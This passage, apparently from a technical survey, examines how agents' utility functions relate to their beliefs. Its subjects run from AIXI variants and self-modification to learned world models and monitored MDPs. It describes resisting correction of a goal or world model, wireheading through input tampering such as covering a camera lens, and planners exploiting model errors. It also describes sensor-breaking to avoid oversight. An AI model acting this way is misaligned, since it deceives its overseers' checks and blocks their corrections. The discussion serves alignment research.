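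Making the utility function read the agent's beliefs correctly is harder. If the function misreads some beliefs and scores them too highly, the agent can seek out those beliefs without tampering with its senses. The beliefs also have to contain the relevant fact. Training a model to predict observations rewards it for representing progress on a task only if some possible observation would reveal that progress. Programs A and A′ show the same images whether the stone is diamond or glass, so no observation would reveal which it is.

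Whether the agent and its reward function share sensors also matters. If they use the same camera, faking the input deprives the agent of information it may need, much as in Hibbard's seven-step example. With separate cameras, the agent can fool the reward function's camera and keep watching through its own.

### Would the agent rewrite its own goal?

An agent that has no use for a delusion box might still replace its utility function with one that rewards using it. To study this, Hibbard considered policies that choose, after every history, both an action and the policy to use next. His Proposition 4 states that the best such policy keeps itself. A strictly better replacement would have to do better after at least one possible next percept. That is impossible, because the best policy already picks the best pair of action and next policy after every percept.

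The proof assumes that the agent discounts later utility at a constant rate, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The result applies to any utility function on histories, so it isn't a benefit specific to model-based utility.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the result depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, good play earns 0.5 per step, and an agent that no longer cares about chess earns 0.1 by the original utility function.

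| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act on | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | either policy | 5 | 10 |
| ignorant | its current utility function | its current policy | 5 | 5 |
| realistic | its current utility function | the policy it will have then | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent between keeping its goal and replacing it, so it might replace it by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it foresees that its successor would play badly. Everitt and colleagues proved that, for realistic agents, every policy that is optimal at the start makes only harmless modifications, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, which is also true for ignorant agents.

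This theorem assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do, and that neither its beliefs about percepts nor its utility depends on which modifications it has made. It covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, and it doesn't rule out input tampering, such as the chess agent altering the chess program so that it reports a win.

Ring and Orseau argued that if the environment can overwrite an agent's code, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box would behave as if its only goal were to survive. The box already gives it the maximum reward, so the only thing it can still lose is its own code.

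Keeping a goal is a drawback if the designer made a mistake in it, because the realistic agent resists correction. Like Hibbard's agents, it may also have a motive to prevent planned updates to its utility function, so it might turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

An agent whose rewards depend on its beliefs has the same problem with its model of the world. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that stores 90% confidence in one state over another as (0.9, 0.1), and a replacement that stores it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old model would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although the world had not changed. An agent that foresees this may refuse the new model, even if it predicts better, or insist on rewriting the reward function to match. An agent that plans as though its current model will guide all its later choices has no such motive,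 but someone else must then make sure that the reward function interprets the new model correctly.

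## When the true world is not among the hypotheses

A utility function that reads the agent's model correctly can still give wrong answers if the model doesn't resemble the world. Most of the examples so far have assumed realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses is the true world. Mennen's agent in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* depends heavily on realizability, because the true state of the world counts only if some program in the sum computes it.

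In the LessWrong discussion of Mennen's and Heinisch's proposals, a commenter argued that the true world is unlikely to be among the agent's hypotheses. The commenter accepted that the idea works if AIXI's definition literally describes the universe. The agent would then run on a hypercomputer (a machine that can compute what no Turing machine can), the world would run on an ordinary computer, and the utility function would depend only on the world, so the true world would be one of the agent's programs.

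It is more reasonable to assume that the world is at least as complex as the agent, since the agent is part of it. AIXI is uncomputable, so a world that contains AIXI is uncomputable too, and no program in the mixture matches it exactly. Limiting the agent's computing power doesn't remove the problem. For example, there are about two million programs of up to 20 bits, so an agent that runs each of them for 1,000 steps per cycle needs about two billion steps per cycle. Simulating a world that contains this agent's computer would normally take at least as many steps, but the agent stops every program after 1,000.

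If the true world is not among the hypotheses, the mixture contains only approximations of it. As the agent updates on its percepts, it gives more weight to the approximations that predict them well, whether or not they assign the right utility. The agent never evaluates its utility function on the true state, and the commenter saw no reason why an approximation that predicts percepts well should also be good for calculating utility.

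### Two approximations of a vault

Suppose the stone in the vault is a diamond. In each cycle the agent receives a reading from a light meter, either "bright" or "dim". The readings depend on a lamp that flickers in a pattern too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to capture, and 80% of the readings are bright. The agent has two programs left, each with a simplified lamp. As before, keeping a diamond has utility 1, keeping glass 0 and selling the stone 0.4.

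| | Diamond program (20 bits) | Glass program (22 bits) | True world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bright reading | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Utility of keeping the stone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight at the start | 4/5 | 1/5 | not a hypothesis |
| Extra prediction error after 100,000 readings | 190 bits | 44 bits | 0 |
| Weight after 100,000 readings | about $2^{-144}$ | almost 1 | not a hypothesis |

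The table measures prediction error by the logarithm of the probability that a program gave to each reading. A program's extra error is how much worse it does than a forecaster who always gives "bright" a probability of 0.80, if exactly 80,000 readings are bright. The glass program models the lamp slightly better, which gives it an advantage of 146 bits, far more than the diamond program's initial advantage of 2 bits.

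At the start, the agent assigns a probability of 0.814 to a bright reading and a utility of 0.8 to keeping the diamond, so it doesn't sell. After 100,000 readings, the probability is 0.79 and the utility is almost 0, so it sells. Its forecast of the meter has improved, but its estimate of the utility has become much worse.

Adding a program that combines the better lamp with a diamond may not help, because it would predict the same percepts as the glass program, so no readings could raise its probability relative to that program's.

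Goodhart's law makes matters worse, because an agent that searches for the best-looking plan will tend to find plans whose utility its approximations overestimate. Suppose 100 plans are each worth 0.5, but the agent overestimates half of them by 0.3 and underestimates the others by 0.3. It will choose a plan it thinks is worth 0.8.

### Why predictions survive

The mixture's predictions have a guarantee that doesn't require realizability. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, so it gives any sequence of percepts at least as much probability as any one hypothesis $\nu$ contributes. If $w$ is the starting weight of $\nu$, then

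$$-\log_2 \xi(e \,\|\, a) \;\le\; -\log_2 \nu(e \,\|\, a) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w} .$$

The left side is the mixture's total prediction error, and the right side is the error of $\nu$ plus a constant. The inequality holds for every sequence of percepts, whatever produced it. In the vault, the glass program starts with weight 1/5, so the mixture's error over 100,000 readings exceeds the glass program's by at most about 2.3 bits. Solomonoff's method therefore predicts about as well as any computable predictor, even in an uncomputable world.

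Realizability adds stronger guarantees, such as the limit on wrong predictions that Leike and Hutter cite for computable sequences. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the term "grain of truth" for the condition that the mixture gives positive weight to the true combination of environment and policy. If the condition holds, the mixture's forecast of the entire future almost surely converges to the true probabilities. The condition fails in the vault, where the agent's forecast approaches 0.79 instead of 0.80.

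Utility has no comparable guarantee, because a program loses weight for being wrong about the stone only if the error changes its forecast of some percept. Learned world models can likewise predict well and still lead to bad plans.

### What smoothness would have to mean

Mennen's proposal could still work if similar programs always had similar utilities. The commenter thought that this assumption carried the whole difficulty. To state it precisely, let $\mu$ be the true world, $\nu$ an approximation and $\delta$ the distance between their predictions of percepts. Let $V_\mu(\pi)$ and $V_\nu(\pi)$ be the expected utilities of a policy $\pi$ in the two worlds. Smoothness would then mean that

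$$|V_\mu(\pi) - V_\nu(\pi)| \le f(\delta) ,$$

where $f(\delta)$ shrinks to 0 as $\delta$ does.

One suitable distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If utility lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the history, the expected utilities under two distributions over complete histories differ by at most the total variation distance between them. The glass program and the true world are only 0.01 apart by this measure for the next meter reading.

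Over many cycles, however, small errors in predicting each step can add up to a large error in expected utility, even when utility is history-based. Suppose utility is 1 if at least 79.5% of 100,000 readings are bright, and 0 otherwise. Reaching that threshold is almost certain in the true world, but has a probability of only about 0.00005 under the glass program. If utility is instead the fraction of readings that are bright, the program's error in expected utility stays at 0.01.

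For a state-based utility, the condition is more restrictive. When two programs predict the same percepts, $\delta$ is 0, so their utilities must be equal, even if one program's world contains a diamond and the other's a perfect imitation. A designer who wants to distinguish the diamond from the imitation needs to measure the distance between states instead, which requires a common ontology for the true world and its approximations. The designer must also show that programs that predict well have states close to the true one.

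The last requirement is plausible for facts that strongly affect percepts. Suppose the agent can use the heat probe, which is right 99% of the time. Each reading favours the diamond program by about 6.5 bits on average, so about 23 readings would make up its 144-bit deficit. But an agent that is almost certain the stone is glass sees no value in testing it.

Testing early helps only for a while. Three probe readings of "diamond" at the start would add about 20 bits to the diamond program's lead, but the meter readings would cancel the lead after about 15,000 cycles. The glass program ends up ahead because the agent treats a flaw in its model of the lamp as evidence about the stone. Hypotheses that leave the lamp's pattern unspecified, as the sets of distributions in infra-Bayesian physicalism can, would avoid this particular mistake.

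### Standing outside the world

The true world also contains the agent, and AIXI's hypotheses account for this badly. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. Nothing in the game can overwrite how the player chooses. Arbital's *ontology identification* entry sets such problems aside by giving its diamond maximizer a processor that is similarly separate from its environment.

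A utility function over world states may depend on the agent's hardware, either because the designer values the hardware or because protecting a diamond requires a working computer. An environment program can contain a computer that looks like the agent's, but AIXI's formula doesn't connect that computer to the agent's choices, so actions arrive on the action tape whatever happens to the computer.

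Suppose the vault has a strong lock and a weak lock. After choosing a lock, the agent has to press "close" instead of "open". The strong lock always protects the diamond if the agent presses "close", but switching it on overheats the agent's memory and makes it press a random button. The weak lock doesn't affect the memory and protects the diamond with probability 0.8. AIXI assumes it will press the right button, so it values the weak lock at 0.8 and the strong lock at 1, although the strong lock is really worth 0.5.

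Experience may not correct this mistake. If the faulty memory makes the agent press "open", the history records "open" followed by the loss of the diamond, which is consistent with the hypothesis that pressing "close" would have worked. Defining utility on the diamond doesn't help, because the error is in the agent's assumption about its own future actions.

*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue on LessWrong, considers training such an agent to avoid destroying itself. One speaker suggests giving a robot a series of growing punishments so that it learns to fear a very large one and stays away from cliffs. The other replies that the expected punishment might have to be about as large as the agent's greatest future reward, and that fear of it might then dominate everything the agent does. The second speaker also objects that this amounts to making the agent model reality badly. With a state-based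 utility, a designer could directly assign a low value to a broken robot, but the agent would still plan as though it could always choose its next action.

### Joint AIXI

An obvious remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study this design under the name joint AIXI. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the whole sequence $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots$, so a single hypothesis can account for both the agent's actions and its percepts. To evaluate an action, the agent conditions on having taken it, which gives more weight to the hypotheses that assigned that action higher probability.

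This makes actions evidence about hidden facts. Suppose that a thief is present with probability 1/2 and that, according to the hypotheses, the agent guards the vault in 80% of the worlds with a thief and 20% of the worlds without one. Guarding saves the diamond from a thief half the time, and resting never does. Utility is 1 if the diamond is safe and 0 otherwise. An agent that treats its action only as a cause values guarding at 0.75 and resting at 0.5. An agent that conditions on its action as Joint AIXI does would value guarding at only 0.6, because guarding suggests a thief, and resting at 0.8, so it would rest.

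Joint AIXI is outside its own hypothesis class, because its policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore examine what it learns when an adversary chooses the actions. In their simplest environment, the reward always equals the action just taken, which is 0 or 1. They prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the correct rewards falls to 0. AIXI's ordinary mixture keeps this probability above a positive constant for every sequence of actions.

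The troublesome sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. They do prove that the mixture learns to predict any deterministic environment in its class, whatever actions the adversary chooses, if its probabilities for the next symbol are rescaled to add up to 1. They doubt that this extends to random environments.

Utility over environment states has no definite meaning in this model, because its rewards are part of the percepts and its hypotheses are distributions over histories. The same mixture can be written as a sum over programs that print both actions and percepts. A designer could define utility on the runs of these programs, and those runs might include the agent's own computer. Each run would fix the agent's actions, so the utility of an action would be an average over the runs in which the agent takes it. This would have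 the same consequences as in the thief example.

### Space-time embedded agents

Orseau and Ring went further in 2012 and let the environment compute the agent. At each step, the environment can replace the agent's program with another, so the agent's code has a history of its own. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) gives the expected utility as

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big] .$$

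Here $\pi_t$ is the agent's policy at step $t$, $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of its earlier policies, $\rho$ is a probability distribution over such sequences, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The formula has no maximum over later actions. The designers choose the first policy, and the environment determines the rest.

Suppose utility is 1 in every step where the agent's original code is intact, and the steps after the first have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Code that survives each step with probability 0.9 has an expected utility of 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. With a survival probability of 0.99, the expected utility is about 0.98, so the designers should choose the sturdier code. Unlike AIXI, this framework can also describe the overheated memory.

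Here utility has a definite meaning, but its input is the agent's code, not the state of the vault. A diamond can affect the utility only through traces it leaves in the agent's program, such as a stored image, and a forged image could leave the same traces. In Orseau and Ring's most extreme version, the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

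### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead enlarges the hypothesis set to include worlds with agents of the same kind. Its hypotheses, called universes, are distributions over complete histories of actions and percepts, as in joint AIXI. But adding the agent to the set changes the agent's beliefs and therefore its behaviour, so the new agent may again be missing from the set.

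Reflective oracles solve this problem. An oracle answers questions that no ordinary program can, and a reflective oracle answers questions about machines that use the same oracle. Researchers at MIRI used one to build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include worlds containing other agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach to embeddedness, partly because some reflective oracles are limit computable, although the agent still has unlimited computing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also develops an alternative, in which the hypotheses can consult the agent's own prediction method, and proves that such a predictor exists.

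This restores the grain of truth for computable environments that contain these agents, which answers part of the commenter's objection. If a designer defined utility on the internal states of the machines, the sum would now include the true machine. It would also include other machines that produce the same percepts, and their relative weights would still depend on the prior. The theory itself doesn't define utility over environment states. Its value function is a discounted sum of the rewards in the percepts.

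Adding one would raise a further difficulty. Like joint AIXI, the agent conditions on its own actions, so every history needs a positive probability. Including a single universe that produces completely random histories satisfies this condition, known in the theory as a "grain of uncertainty". But suppose every universe with a vault assigns probability 1 to the agent guarding it. The agent would then evaluate taping the lens only in the random universe, which may contain no vault or diamond.

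The theory also leaves out changes to the agent's policy, whether the agent or the environment makes them. The overheated memory is such a change, so even a universe that contains the agent's computer would not lead the agent to prefer the weak lock.

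## Objectives over the latent states of learned world models

Nobody can run AIXI or build a reflective oracle, but researchers train agents that choose actions using a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how the environment will respond to those actions. As in Hibbard's 2012 proposal, the agent learns one model and applies its objective to that model's internal states.

This kind of internal state, called a latent state, is a list of numbers. The network's encoder computes it from the agent's percepts, and another part of the network predicts how it will change after an action. Apart from some random sampling, the latent state depends only on past actions and percepts, so any score assigned to it is also a function of that history. Whether the score reflects the state of the world or only the percepts depends on how the designers define it.

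### Rewards predicted from the latent state

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, an agent that learns to act inside its own predictions. Its latent state has two parts, a running memory $h_t$ and a code $z_t$ for the current percept $x_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) .$$

The model also learns to guess $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, so it can continue without new percepts. It reconstructs the percept from the latent state and predicts the reward. The part of the training loss that concerns the reward is

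$$-\ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward the agent received. This term is small when the model gave a high probability to that reward.

A second network, the actor, chooses the actions. It learns from imagined futures of 16 steps, starting from situations in the agent's past. A third network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come from each state, $v_t$. The actor tries to raise the return

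$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t \big[(1-\lambda)\, v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big] ,$$

in which $r_t$ is now a predicted reward, $c_t$ is 0 if the episode ends and 1 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how much the actor relies on the critic. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.997. If rewards arrived at a steady rate, the 16 imagined steps would hold only about 5% of the discounted total, so almost all of the return would come from the critic's estimates.

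If the vault's reward comes from an automatic check of the camera image, DreamerV3 has the same incentive as AIXI to tape a picture over the lens. Its latent state may well record that the lens is taped, because the memory $h_t$ includes past actions. But the agent received a reward of 1 in those states, so the reward predictor learns to predict that faulty reward, however much information the latent state contains.

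In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a later agent, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, without letting it play the game during training. The recordings included a log of game events, which the researchers used to assign rewards for 20 tasks on the way to finding a diamond. These labels are better because each log entry records a fact about the game itself, whereas AIXI's reward is whatever arrives on its percept tape.

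In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it obtained a diamond in 0.7%.

The event log covers only the recordings. No game runs in an imagined future, so nothing is logged there, and the agent instead pursues latent states that resemble those in which the log recorded a success. The resemblance can be loose because items in the player's inventory sometimes become unclear or change in the model's imagined videos.

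### States that predict only reward

MuZero, a system that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, doesn't try to predict what it will see. It uses three functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \ldots, o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k) .$$

MuZero searches through possible sequences of actions using three learned functions. The first turns past observations into a latent state. The second predicts the next latent state and the immediate reward. The third predicts a policy $p^k$, which suggests promising actions, and a value $v^k$, the total reward to expect. Training adjusts all three so that the predicted rewards, values and policies match their targets. According to *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), the reward target is the reward the environment actually gave.

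According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". *Combining Off and On-Policy Training in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that the observations need not be recoverable from it.

The choice of reward matters more in MuZero than in DreamerV3. Suppose the camera check gives a reward of 1 both when the diamond is safe and when a photograph covers the lens, and that the same rewards follow in either case. MuZero can use one latent state for both situations without making its predictions less accurate. A designer who later wanted to define utility on the diamond could not use that state to distinguish them. DreamerV3 has to reconstruct its percepts, so its state at least keeps information about what the camera showed.

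### Distance to a goal image

Another group of agents learns a model without any rewards and receives a goal afterwards, in the form of a picture. In DINO-WM, which Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced, the encoder is DINOv2, a network that already turns images into useful lists of numbers. Its weights stay fixed while a predictor learns how actions change its output. To reach a goal image $o_g$, the agent looks for actions that minimize

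$$\|\hat z_T - \mathrm{enc}(o_g)\|^2 ,$$

the sum of squared differences between the predicted latent state after $T$ steps and the encoding of the goal image. The search, called the cross-entropy method, samples many action sequences, keeps the best ones, samples new sequences near them and repeats.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the same approach to robot arms. Its encoder learned from video, and its predictor learned from about 62 hours of robot recordings, which contained no rewards or labels for success. The version that plans, V-JEPA 2-AC, minimizes the sum of absolute differences instead of squares:

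$$\|P(a_{1:T}; s_k, z_k) - z_g\|_1 ,$$

where $P$ is the predictor, $s_k$ the position of the gripper, $z_k$ the encoding of the current image and $z_g$ the encoding of the goal image. After each action the robot plans again from a new image.

The researchers tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, with 10 trials of each task in each laboratory. The arms reached the target position in every trial. They picked up a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and moved the cup to a new place in 80%. For this last task, the model also needed two pictures of intermediate steps. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

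This objective is defined over percepts, even though the formula contains no reward, so a glass copy or a good photograph in front of the lens can satisfy it as well as a diamond. The encoder can lose further information, because it may give almost the same encoding to two images that differ in a detail that matters to the designer.

### Costs built in by the designer

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a co-author of DINO-WM, proposed a different source of goals in his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His agent minimizes a cost on the latent states that its world model predicts:

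$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s) .$$

The intrinsic cost $IC$ measures immediate discomfort, such as damage or low energy. The designer fixes it in advance, and LeCun wanted it to stay fixed so that the agent's behaviour wouldn't drift towards something harmful. The trainable critic $TC$ learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

Making the cost function immutable prevents what Everitt and colleagues call reward function tampering, provided that the agent can't alter the hardware, but it doesn't determine what the function should take as input. A cost function for low battery can read a battery gauge, whose format the designer knows, but the goal then concerns the gauge, and a gauge that reads too high would satisfy it. A cost function for losing a diamond raises the matching problem that Hibbard left open.

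### Rotating the latent space

Learned models can store the same information in many ways, just as different programs can print the same percepts. Let $R$ be a rotation of the latent space and $R^{-1}$ the rotation that undoes it. For any model with an encoder, a predictor and a decoder (which turns latent states back into images), there is another model:

$$\mathrm{enc}'(o) = R\,\mathrm{enc}(o), \qquad \mathrm{pred}'(z, a) = R\,\mathrm{pred}(R^{-1}z, a), \qquad \mathrm{dec}'(z) = \mathrm{dec}(R^{-1}z) .$$

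A second world model can have latent states that are rotated copies of the original model's, with a decoder that reverses the rotation before producing an image. The two models then predict the same images after every sequence of actions, and their squared errors in predicting the next latent state are equal because rotation preserves distances. No data can favour one over the other, so which one an agent learns depends on its random starting weights and the details of its training.

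Suppose a latent state $(d, l)$ has two numbers, where $d$ is 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if not, and $l$ is the brightness of a lamp. A designer inspects the model and sets the utility equal to the first number. Retraining then rotates the latent space by 90 degrees, so the state $(d, l)$ becomes $(-l, d)$. The model's predictions are exactly as good as before, but the utility now equals minus the brightness of the lamp. The agent therefore switches off the lamp and has no reason to guard the diamond.

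DreamerV3 has a version of this problem because part of its latent state consists of discrete codes, which a new training run could assign to situations in a different order. Evidence that separate networks represent the same inputs as similar doesn't solve it, since rotating a network's representations leaves those similarities unchanged.

An objective holds up better if something outside the coordinates fixes it. Designers can refit a reward predictor to the same observed rewards after each retraining. A goal image passes through the new encoder, so the goal rotates together with the predicted states. But the ranking of plans can still change if the distance itself depends on the coordinates. Suppose plan A ends at a difference of (3, 0) from the goal and plan B at (2, 2):

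| Coordinates | Squared distance: A, B | Sum of absolute differences: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| original | 9, 8 (B wins) | 3, 4 (A wins) |
| rotated by 45 degrees | 9, 8 (B wins) | 4.2, 2.8 (B wins) |
| first number halved | 2.25, 5 (A wins) | 1.5, 3 (A wins) |

Rotating the latent space leaves DINO-WM's squared distance unchanged but can change V-JEPA 2-AC's sum of absolute differences. Rescaling a coordinate can change both, even though the predicted images stay the same if the predictor and decoder adjust to compensate. Both systems use a frozen encoder, which fixes their coordinates, but those coordinates come from pretraining that was unrelated to the goal.

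### Lower prediction error without better plans

Researchers usually judge a world model by how well it predicts. In 2020, Lambert and colleagues reported that the accuracy of one-step predictions doesn't reliably correlate with better control, and they named this gap between predictive accuracy and task success "objective mismatch."

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, tested whether the same gap exists in models that predict their own latent states. They used LeWorldModel, which learns its encoder and predictor together and plans with the squared distance to a goal image. It is a JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), a type of model that predicts the encoding of the next image instead of the image itself.

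Raw errors aren't comparable between such models because each learns its own latent scale. Cheung and He therefore trained a decoder to read physical quantities, such as the position of a block, from encodings of real images. They froze this decoder and applied it to the predicted latent states to measure error in physical units. Then they continued training the published model for five epochs (passes through the training data), with three training runs per environment, and tested planning after each epoch.

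In PushT, a task that requires pushing a block into place, the first epoch cut prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four epochs cut the error by another 11%, but success only reached 94.7%. Across the 15 models saved after the first epoch, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. In TwoRoom, where the agent must pass through a door between two rooms, the error fell by 93% and success changed by −0.7 points (confidence interval −4.2 to +3.1).

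Cheung and He checked whether PushT was too easy to show an improvement by looking at trials in which the block started somewhere rare in the training data. Success in these trials began at 80%, rose to 89% after one epoch and ended at 87.5%, so there was still room to improve.

Each evaluation used 50 trajectories, which by the paper's estimate is too few to detect differences below about 4 to 7 points, and unmodified models varied by up to 26 points between evaluation seeds. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from the later epochs but not a small one. It also doesn't show why the benefit stopped.

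### When a shorter latent distance means being farther away

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) offers an explanation for TwoRoom. It studies a reproduction of LeWorldModel that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Prediction error was not the main problem, because after 75 imagined steps it was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved, and the planner looked ahead only 25 steps.

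The trouble was the distance that the planner minimized. Singh encoded images of positions throughout the environment and compared how far apart they were in the latent space and in the rooms:

| True distance | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Beyond about 80 units, moving towards the goal barely changes the score, and beyond about 120 units, moving away can improve it. In 26 of the 37 failed trials, the agent finished farther from the goal than it started.

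The latent state contained the missing information, since a linear function of it explained 99% of the variation in the agent's position. Singh then replaced the planning cost but kept the same encoder and predictor. The agent reached 88% of the faraway goals when the cost was the distance between decoded positions, and 98% when it was a small network's estimate of the number of steps between two images.

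The step-counting network was less accurate about straight-line distance but better for planning, where the number of steps to the goal matters more. Its output was 24% higher for pairs of points on opposite sides of the wall than for equally distant pairs in the same room, whereas the latent distance was 4% lower for the pairs separated by the wall.

Singh compared four trained models and found that the ones whose latent distances best matched true distances also planned best over long distances. He also says that long-distance success falls as prediction accuracy rises, but his figures support this only loosely. Among the three models for which he reports errors, the least accurate succeeded 80% of the time, the most accurate 26%, and the one in between 14%. He tested only one environment, with one training run per model.

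Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) note in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that an object's position and orientation can be easy to decode from a latent state yet barely affect latent distances. Their method, SCALE, trains the encoder so that latent distances correlate with distances between the states that matter for the task. It planned better than LeWorldModel in manipulation and navigation tasks. However, the designer has to supply those states during training, which amounts to naming the relevant variables.

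Training on the number of steps between images avoids that requirement. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) describes a model trained this way that beat LeWorldModel by 14.2 percentage points on a cube-moving task. The model planned with ordinary latent distance in that task, so the training had made that distance more useful.

*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) trains the encoder so that distance approximates how hard it is to get from one state to another. A quasi-distance, which can differ by direction, gave the best results. This suits changes that are hard to reverse, such as burning a diamond. According to the paper, its training method is biased in random environments.

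All these repairs better measure how close the agent is to a goal image, but none adds information that the image leaves out. Latent states may also omit some of the image's detail by design. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compared models that predict latent states with models that predict images and found that latent prediction held up better when the goal was 25 planning steps away. It attributes this to latent prediction dropping unpredictable details that don't matter for control. A designer who cared about one of those details would have no latent variable on which to define utility.

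### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

Goodhart's law affects planning with learned models too. Researchers call it model exploitation when a planner picks actions because the model overestimates their results.

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. In the most predictable version of the model, it survived for an average of 2,086 time steps, but in the real game it lasted only 193, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers made the model's predictions more random, average survival fell to 918 steps in the model and rose to 1,092 in the game.

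Learned objectives have a similar weakness. Singh trained his step-counting network on encodings of real images, while the planner applied it to imagined states. In his own reproduction this made little difference, because the predictions were accurate. With the original LeWorldModel weights, the network's average error rose by 74% on imagined states. Training it on imagined states as well reduced the increase to 11%, but the agent reached only 34% of the faraway goals, compared with 70% for the simpler decoded-position cost. This shows that a learned cost becomes unreliable away from its training data, but not that planning selected for the errors.

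Builders of these systems limit the search accordingly. V-JEPA 2-AC considers only movements of up to about 13 centimetres per action, because larger ones were rare in its training data. In Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues trained the dynamics on ordinary recordings and left out the extra clips of successful play, to keep the model from imagining success too readily. They also penalize the actor for straying from human play:

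$$\frac{0.5}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} \ln \pi(a \mid s) \;-\; \frac{0.5}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+} \ln \pi(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{0.3}{N}\sum \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}\big] .$$

The set $D^+$ contains the imagined states in which the return was at least as high as the critic had estimated, and $D^-$ contains the others. Minimizing this loss makes the actions taken in $D^+$ more likely and those taken in $D^-$ less likely. The loss uses only whether a return reached the critic's estimate, so a greatly overestimated return has no more influence than a modest success. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a policy that imitates human players, averaged over all $N$ states. This penalty keeps the agent near situations where the event log provided correct labels, but it also discourages good strategies that people never tried.

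### Rewards the agent cannot see

Reward predictors raise a further question when rewards are missing from part of the training data. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, proposed a framework for agents that don't always see their rewards. The environment produces a true reward $r^e_t$ at every step, while the agent receives a proxy

$$\hat r_t \sim M(r^e_t, s^m_t, a^m_t) ,$$

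which may be "no reward visible". Here $M$ represents a monitor, such as a person or a sensor, with its own state $s^m_t$, and $a^m_t$ is an action that affects it, such as asking for feedback. Monitoring may also carry its own reward $r^m_t$, for example a small penalty for each request. The agent has to maximize the discounted sum of $r^e_t + r^m_t$, including rewards that it never sees.

In one example, a household robot spills water while its owner is away. Nobody complains, but the spill is still bad. The robot shouldn't conclude that everything is allowed when nobody is watching, or that breaking the sensors is a good way to avoid criticism.

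Some of these problems have no learnable solution. A problem is "solvable" if the same policy is best under all the reward functions that the agent's observations can't tell apart. Otherwise it is "unsolvable", for the same reason that an agent can't learn whether program A or A′ is true. Kosoy's instrumental reward functions avoid this case by excluding rewards that no experiment could detect.

In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) studied what neural networks do in such cases. Their agent waters eight plants on a 10 by 10 grid. Its reward is 1 for watering a dry plant, -1 for a wet one and -0.2 for the floor. A reward model learns from the visible rewards and predicts the rest, and the agent learns from the model's predictions.

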